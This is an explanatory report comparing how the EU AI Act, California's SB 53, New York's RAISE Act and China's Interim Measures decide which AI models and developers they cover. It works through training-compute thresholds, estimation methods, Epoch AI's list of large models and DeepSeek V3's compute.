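# Which AI Models the EU, California, New York and China Regulate: Released Models Tested Against the Four Coverage Rules

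## What brings a model or its developer under each law

Frontier AI regulation places safety duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The European Union included such duties in its AI Act of 2024, and the part on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. China's rules, the oldest of the four, date from 2023 and deal with the content that AI services produce as much as with the kind of safety the other three laws cover.

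Each jurisdiction has its own test for who must comply, so a model can be covered by one law but not another. In the EU, California and New York, the test starts with the amount of computation used to train the model. China's rules apply when somebody offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much computation was used in training.

### Training compute and FLOP

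A language model consists of many numbers, called parameters, which a computer gradually adjusts as it processes training text. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. A single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP that training takes. Chip makers use a different measure, FLOP per second, for the speed of their products. Because training totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times that.

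The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to work out the total. One starts from the model itself. For a large dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other method starts from the hardware:

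C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak achieved in practice. One of the Commission's examples is a billion-parameter language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At half the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that training used roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same speed, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need a little over three weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly eight months to reach 10^26.

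Compute appeals to legislators because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. Developers can make this estimate because training a large model means reserving thousands of chips in advance. Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, but it is only a proxy for capability. *Recital 111* of the AI Act calls it only "one of the relevant approximations" and provides for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve.

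### The European Union's two tiers

The AI Act has one tier for all general-purpose AI models and a stricter tier for those with systemic risk. It defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to check without testing the model, so the European Commission added an indicator. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute.

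In unusual cases, the definition overrides the indicator. A model that only transcribes speech stays outside the tier even at 10^24 FLOP, because it does one narrow job. The Commission treats models that only play chess, forecast the weather or compose music the same way. A model below 10^23 FLOP still belongs in the tier if it is general. The models that matter in a comparison with the American laws clearly belong in the tier, because they are all large language models far above 10^23 FLOP.

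Providers in the broad tier must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers in the stricter tier must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

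Under *Article 51*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, a model belongs in the stricter tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The EU compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption. The law treats a model above it as having high-impact capabilities until the provider shows otherwise.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that matches the best models in the world would seem to meet the capability condition without any decision by the European Commission. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, it recognises only two triggers for notification, and both involve compute: crossing the EU threshold, or making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The developer of a capable model below the threshold therefore has no duty to notify the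 Commission, and in practice the model enters the stricter tier only if the Commission acts.

**How a provider can rebut the presumption.** The current text of *Article 52*, published by the European Commission, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and filing the arguments does not suspend any of its duties.

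The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission reads this as a level that moves with the frontier, so as the frontier advances, a provider has a stronger case that a model barely above 10^25 FLOP lacks such capabilities. The provider would support that case with actual or forecast benchmark results, which the Commission would weigh together with how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model with good mitigations still has the risks that those mitigations address. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

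**Designation under Annex XIII.** The Commission can also place a model in the stricter tier by decision, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the more technical ones: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the rest, which cover benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools, reach in the EU market and the number of registered end-users. A model is presumed to meet the reach criterion once it has 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Meeting that one criterion does not designate a model by itself, but it gives the Commission a way to designate a widely used model that was trained with little compute.

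A designated provider takes on the duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, it can ask for a reassessment if it gives objective and new reasons. The Commission can also designate the model of a provider that crossed the threshold and failed to notify it, but the duties then run from the moment the model first met the condition, and the provider risks a fine. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

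### What counts towards the EU figure

The presumption depends on cumulative training compute, which covers more than the pre-training run that first gives a model its general abilities. Under Recital 111, it includes all activities before deployment that aim to make the model more capable, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The total includes any compute that directly updates the parameters, so it includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

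A provider may leave out compute used for evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It may also leave out compute used for failed experiments whose only result was what the researchers learned, for training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and for repeating calculations to save memory. Separate rules cover synthetic data and models that an outside company modifies. Only compute that directly updates the parameters counts toward the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

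All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer doesn't lower its total by training with 8-bit numbers, which modern chips process much faster than more precise ones.

The Commission also counts everything a provider does to a model, from the start of its large pre-training run through any changes after release, as part of the same model. A provider whose model starts below the threshold must therefore keep tracking its total compute, because several rounds of post-training could push the model over 10^25 FLOP even months after release.

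Providers estimate their own training compute. They report the estimate to two significant figures, describe their method and aim for accuracy within 30 per cent. A provider with an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore report a model below the threshold, even though the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

The Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement of the Act on the guidelines, so in practice they are the rules for a provider deciding whether to notify. However, the guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

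### Release, open-source licences and the 2027 date

However much compute a model used, the AI Act covers it only if somebody places it on the Union market, which means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this rule applies wherever the provider is based. The same text exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market.

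The European Commission says a developer can place a model on the market by offering it through an application programming interface (API, which lets other software call the model), a public repository, a cloud service, a website chatbot or a mobile app, among other ways. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider. A Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights, the parameter values needed to run the model, therefore places the model on the EU market with a single upload that Europeans can download. The developer can avoid becoming the provider by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product for Europe, that company becomes the provider.

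Even a model that never leaves its developer's servers counts as on the market if the developer uses it in processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that only experiments with an unreleased model has not put it on the market.

Open-source release exempts a qualifying provider from only some of the EU's requirements. The provider does not have to draw up the technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk unless the provider rebuts the presumption.

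The conditions require that anyone be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and that the weights, the architecture and information on usage be public. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The provider may not charge for the model, and the Commission counts it as charging if the model is available only on the provider's own website, with advertisements. The provider may sell optional support and place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

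Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025). According to the Commission's guidelines, the extra time covers such a model for its entire lifecycle. Given the broad view of what a model is, if a provider released a model in June 2025 and has kept training it since, the updated versions also appear to have until August 2027. A new pre-training run creates a new model, to which the ordinary dates apply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of models newer than August 2025 up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

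The EU's first amendment to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Its most discussed change postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which are applications in regulated products and sensitive fields, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, leaves Articles 51 to 55, Annex XIII and the 2027 date for older models unchanged. It does stop the Commission from giving a code of practice for model providers general validity by formal act, and it makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor for most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. The Commission keeps its power to change the 10^25 figure, which is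 under review.

### California and New York

SB 53 defines frontier models by their training compute. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended that September, a foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A provider cannot rebut this classification by showing that the model is weak. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law however capable it is, because officials cannot designate models below the threshold.

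Some training methods use whole numbers for part of the work, and the statute's mention of integer operations ensures that this work counts. The EU achieved the same result through guidance. The statute also counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model, so post-training counts in California as it does in the EU. But the statute has no equivalent of the Commission's annex and doesn't specify how to treat compute used for discarded experiments, reward models or generating training data. The omission doesn't matter for a model well above or below 10^26 operations, but careful lawyers could reach different totals for one near the threshold.

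The duties fall on a frontier developer, a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, intended compute is enough, so a company that has started a training run and plans to exceed 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, even if it has released nothing. This is the sharpest difference from the EU, where the rules apply only once a model reaches the market. The definition also refers to the computing power that the person itself has used or intends to use. On the most natural reading, a start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model on a small budget does not become a frontier developer.

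Under a second test, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. Revenue from any line of business counts, so a small laboratory inside a retail or gaming group can be a large frontier developer even if it sells no AI. An independent laboratory with a model of the same size may stay below the threshold for years. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first passes $500 million in the spring becomes large the following January.

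Every frontier developer in California, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Employees who work on such risks have whistleblower protection, even at smaller frontier developers.

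The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. They must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. Their transparency reports must summarise the model's risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, and give staff an anonymous channel for concerns. Civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that omits its transparency report breaks the law but does not face that penalty.

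The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the items in the basic transparency report: a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. The list does not include compute, so a company can comply in full without telling the public how much it used. The public learns that a model is above 10^26 operations only if the developer treats it as a frontier model.

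New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with different definitions, but amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53. The threshold of 10^26 operations, the treatment of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the $500 million threshold now match California's. The amendments also removed a clause on distilled models. Three differences in coverage remain. First, the Act applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates, in whole or in part, in New York State, while SB 53 has no such clause. This limit will probably exclude few large models, because a chatbot that New Yorkers can use operates at least partly in the state, but it could matter for an unreleased model that a company trains and tests elsewhere. Second, accredited colleges and universities are exempt to the extent that they engage in academic research. Third, the duties begin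 on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

Like California, New York places some duties on all frontier developers and others only on large ones. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services supervises them.

Federal law could displace both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to pre-empt them. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no such act. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act's starting date is unchanged.

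### China's test of service to the public

China's central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model. Offering the model through an API counts as providing a service. A company, university or research institute that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public is exempt.

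A model's size does not affect whether China's rules apply. A chatbot built on a small model that cost a few thousand dollars to train is covered if people on the mainland can sign up for it. Even the largest model in the country is not covered while its developer keeps it in the laboratory or sells it only abroad. Foreign companies have no general exemption, and the Cyberspace Administration can have a service from outside the mainland blocked if it breaks the rules.

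All providers of a public-facing service have duties concerning the legality of training data, the content of outputs, labelling and the handling of complaints. Article 17 also requires services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The phrase comes from older internet regulation. Rules from 2018 apply it to forums, chat groups, short-video platforms, live streaming and similar functions, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could move people to take particular action. An official can fit almost any open-ended chatbot into that definition, and because it sets no threshold for the number of users, a provider cannot use a calculation to show that its service falls outside.

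China now has more than one filing procedure. For the algorithm filing, under 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider submits its identity, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. A provider that offers the public a service on its own model must also complete a separate generative AI filing, which starts at the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration and includes a review of the training data and test answers. An application that only calls a model with a completed filing can usually follow a simpler registration procedure. Providers base their assessments on the security requirements in a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

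### Duties on a model and duties on a developer

What a law attaches to can matter more than its numerical threshold. In the EU, a provider owes duties for each model separately. A company with one model above 10^25 FLOP and five below has one model in the stricter tier, and its revenue affects at most the size of a fine. In California and New York, a single frontier model makes the company a frontier developer, and its duties then depend on its revenue. The frameworks and reports cover only frontier models, so a large frontier developer's smaller models do not need them. In China, the same model can require a filing when used in one product but not in another.

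A start-up with $50 million in revenue that publishes the weights of a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model worldwide would be in the EU's stricter tier, without the open-source exemption. It would have no obligations in California or New York. A company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model in California and uses it only for its own research would be a large frontier developer there, but the model might not count as being on the market under the EU's AI Act. Neither company would have obligations in China until someone offered its model to the public in mainland China.

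| Test | What it attaches to | What it measures | Who supplies the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose tier | Each model on the EU market, with duties on its provider | Generality; the indicator is more than 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | The provider, by its own estimate |
| EU, systemic-risk tier | Each model on the EU market, with duties on its provider | Capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; otherwise the Annex XIII criteria | The provider notifies the Commission of its estimate; the Commission gathers the evidence for a designation |
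| California, SB 53 | The developer, once it has trained or begun to train a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, including post-training; for large developers, also revenue above $500 million with affiliates | The developer, from its own training records and accounts; the basic public report contains no compute figure |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The developer, for frontier models with a link to New York State | The same compute and revenue lines as in California | The developer, from its own training records and accounts |
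| China, Interim Measures | The service and its provider | Whether the mainland public can use the service; for assessment and filing, its capacity to shape opinion or mobilise people | Nobody supplies a compute figure; the provider describes its service and the authorities judge it |

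## How training compute is estimated from public information

Developers calculate their own training compute but rarely publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it from company disclosures, press reports or leaks. Many public estimates come from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute that keeps a large database of AI models.

Occasionally a developer publishes the total, as Inflection AI did for Inflection-2 (1.0 × 10^25 FLOP). Otherwise, there are three ways to estimate it. The most reliable calculates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. The second most reliable uses the chips and the training time, and the least reliable infers compute from test scores.

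### Counting operations from parameters and tokens

The first method is the Commission's formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its database, explains the 6. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or four, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token.

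The operation count depends on whether a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation or two. Chips usually perform the pair as a single instruction, and some measuring software counts it as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, to match the speeds that chip makers advertise. Counting each pair as one would roughly halve the total.

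Many recent models are mixtures of experts. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models P has to be the active parameters, the part that works on each token. Trinity Large, an open model, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and its training used 17 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to it:

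6 × 13 × 10^9 × 17 × 10^12 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about an eighth of the EU threshold. Using all 400 billion parameters by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25, four times the threshold. The number of tokens in the data set can also mislead, because D counts a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's examples, the data set has only 61 billion tokens, but the developer trained the model on it 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

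The inputs to an estimate usually cover only pre-training, so the result is a minimum. The EU total also includes post-training and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100. Outsiders seldom know how much compute went into either activity. Until late 2024, leaving out post-training made little difference because most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Reinforcement learning has since raised post-training's share.

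### Working from chips and training time

If the number of parameters or tokens is secret, compute can be estimated from the hardware, which may be easier to find out about. The formula is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the length of the training run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. Utilisation is hard to estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so a training run never reaches their advertised speed. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1.

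OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4. Leaked data suggests that the company used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which cites the research firm SemiAnalysis. With the Commission's round figure of 300 trillion operations per second for an A100, 95 days of training and an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the calculation is

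25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × 3 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25, which would correspond to utilisation of about 34 per cent. Assuming 90 days of training at 30 per cent utilisation gives 1.7 × 10^25, and 100 days at 50 per cent gives 3.2 × 10^25. All three estimates are above the EU threshold and below the state threshold, but they depend on the leak being accurate.

A wrong guess about utilisation can put a model on the wrong side of a line. The developer of the European model EngGPT2 measured its own chips' speed and published the calculation in *EngGPT2* (2026): about 250,000 chip-hours, nearly all on A100s, came to 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That implies a utilisation of only about 21 per cent. An outsider who knew the chip-hours and assumed 40 per cent would have arrived at 1.1 × 10^23, just above the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models instead of well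 below it. (The developer classifies the model as general-purpose anyway.)

The number of chip-hours may itself be a guess. For xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI starts from 246 million hours on H100 chips, which it derived from what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It describes xAI's statements as "often vague". At 30 to 50 per cent of the H100's peak speed, those hours give between 2.6 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's published figure is a little higher, about 5 × 10^26.

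Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. A model's training compute therefore can't be estimated by dividing a company's entire stock of chips by its number of models.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

The third method estimates a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a score is some evidence of the compute used. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knew. It then used the curves to find the compute that would correspond to another model's scores, and took the median across all the benchmarks. Because newer models get more out of each operation than older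 ones, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

The institute also tested the method on models whose compute is known. It fitted the curves without a model, then estimated that model's compute. In one test it left out all three sizes of Llama 3 at once.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
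| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (whole family left out) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (whole family left out) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
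| Llama 3 405B (whole family left out) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. There were only seven comparisons, and four involved the same model family. The method wrongly put two models, Qwen-2.5 72B from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama 3 70B, above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The largest error, for DeepSeek-V2, was also an overestimate. A developer that trains unusually efficiently gets better scores from the same compute, so the method overestimates how much compute it used.

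### How far from a threshold is far enough

An estimate supports a legal conclusion only if the conclusion survives the estimate's likely error. If a benchmark estimate can be wrong by a factor of five, a model has to come out at 5 × 10^25 FLOP before one can say with confidence that it passed 10^25. The other methods need smaller margins. A workable rule is:

| Basis of the estimate | Clearly above | Clearly below |
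|---|---|---|
| The developer's own total, or published active parameters and tokens | At least 1.3 times the threshold | At most half the threshold |
| Chips and training time, with some inputs assumed | At least 3 times | At most a third |
| Benchmark scores | At least 5 times | At most a fifth |

An estimate between these limits does not settle whether a model is above the threshold. The margins are a judgement. The 1.3 comes from the European Commission's tolerance of 30 per cent, under which a provider whose true total is more than 1.3 × 10^25 cannot report less than 10^25. The lower limit in the first row is stricter because published figures tend to leave out some of the compute. It allows for post-training and synthetic data that together use as much compute as pre-training, though a developer could use more. The factor of three for hardware is the range that Epoch AI gives for records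 labelled "Confident" in its database.

Under this rule, even the true compute figure for Qwen-2.5 72B is too close to the EU threshold to show which side the model falls on. Another 27 per cent of compute, from synthetic data or later training, would put it over the threshold.

Equal estimates can also differ in reliability. Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o are both estimated at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta published the sizes of its model and training data, so Llama is clearly above the EU threshold and below the state threshold. The GPT-4o estimate comes from benchmark scores and is not enough to establish either for that model. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute at 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the lower end of that range is exactly the EU threshold.

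The European and Californian thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, so weak estimates cannot show that a model falls between them. A benchmark-based estimate would have to be above 5 × 10^25 to show that the model is covered in Europe and below 2 × 10^25 to show that it is not covered in California, and no estimate can be both. A hardware-based estimate would have to fall between 3 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^25. In practice, only published training details or a statement by the developer can show that a model is between the thresholds.

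### Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI has used all three methods to compile a list of models that probably passed 10^25 FLOP. It reviewed recent releases from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, which are known to have enough chips. To find models from less familiar developers, it searched benchmark leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above that threshold. It checked Chinese leaderboards in a similar way, along with the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a public repository.

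The search produced 33 models. Nine are graded "high-precision", mostly because the developer disclosed the number of parameters and tokens. Another 14 are "low-precision" and rest on benchmark scores, training costs or partial hardware details. The remaining ten are "speculative", and eight of those have no figure, only an argument that the model must be above 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, is included because it outperformed a Meta model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP and because OpenAI has more chips than Meta. Only Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, have estimates above the state threshold.

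Many entries are close to the EU threshold. Of the 25 models with a figure, 12 are at or below 2.2 × 10^25, so an average benchmark error would be enough to bring them down to the threshold. Inflection-2 is listed at 1.0 × 10^25, and the AI Act requires more than 10^25, so the rounded figure doesn't settle whether the model crossed the threshold. Besides the 33, the institute names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. For some of them, the range of the estimate includes 10^25. Others rank high enough, and have rich enough developers, to raise the suspicion that they crossed it.

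The grades on the list differ from those in Epoch AI's wider database, where each grade stands for a 90 per cent interval. A "Confident" record should be right within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one within 10 and a "Speculative" one within 31. Each label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and data), so the compute figure may be more certain than its label implies. The labels are also rough. The database's documentation cites GPT-4 as speculative, which, taken literally, would allow anything from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a much wider range than the leaked hardware details suggest.

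A model's absence from the list proves little. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) described an earlier and wider search for models above 10^23 FLOP, which included news searches in 15 languages besides English. They found 81 such models and another 86 that might have qualified but lacked confirmed training details. They also warned that companies may build large models without announcing them. A search by benchmark score can also miss a model that used a great deal of compute but performed poorly, even though the EU presumption would still apply to it.

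### Why estimates for 2026 models are scarcer

The list largely stops in mid-2025. Its newest entries include Claude Opus 4 and Google's Veo 3, both from May of that year, and Grok 4, released that July, is missing. The institute's database is the place to look for newer figures. It had grown to more than 3,700 models when Epoch AI's *AI scaling* recorded an update on 24 November 2026. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, by then 14 months old, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated that November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the largest runs would have grown more than sixfold in those 14 months. Developers have probably trained larger models than Grok 4 without revealing enough for anyone to estimate their training compute.

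Companies already disclosed little in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) assessed 14 companies, of which only IBM and Writer revealed the compute of their final training run. Transparency was lowest for the most compute-intensive models. Disclosure was little better in 2026, even among developers that publish their weights. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open releases against 24 of the index's criteria, and only two releases met the criterion for final training compute. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its early models to 3 for V4-Flash.

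Yet 37 of the 41 releases did give the size of their training data. Anyone can work out the number of parameters from published weights, so the first method still works for many open models, including Chinese ones. It fails for closed models whose developers publish neither number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) introduced estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, but these cover whole companies and do not show how much went into any one model.

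Benchmark scores cannot reliably show how much training compute the leading models used, because these are now reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores depend partly on the compute they use while answering, which does not count as training compute. Epoch AI therefore left them out of its benchmark-based estimates. It also roughly estimates that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. A curve fitted to older models could then overestimate pre-training compute tenfold, the same factor that separates the EU and state thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, likewise concluded that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. It added that DeepSeek was the only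 developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training.

For a closed reasoning model, estimates have to rely on the model it was probably built on and its developer's resources. Epoch AI put OpenAI's o1 and o3 on its list of models above 10^25 FLOP because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had the chips for training at that scale. It left out o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, which it considers likely to be below that threshold because they are smaller.

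## DeepSeek from V3 to V4

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, publishes its models' weights, active parameter counts and training token counts, so anyone can estimate their training compute with the most reliable of the three methods. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and the models built on it are well below the EU threshold by that method. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, comes within about 3 per cent of the threshold before post-training, so its legal position depends on how one counts the remaining compute.

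### V3's training compute

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion work on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so the formula gives

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the state threshold.

DeepSeek also published the chip time, which can be used to check the compute estimate based on the token count. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic but slower links between chips. Running constantly at that peak, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations. The estimate is about 35 per cent of that, within the usual utilisation range of 30 to 50 per cent.

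DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process about twice as fast, so the true ceiling is higher than 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But to reach 10^25 FLOP in the reported hours, the chips would have had to run nearly three times as fast as the token count implies. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training compute and predicts similar figures for V3, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours.

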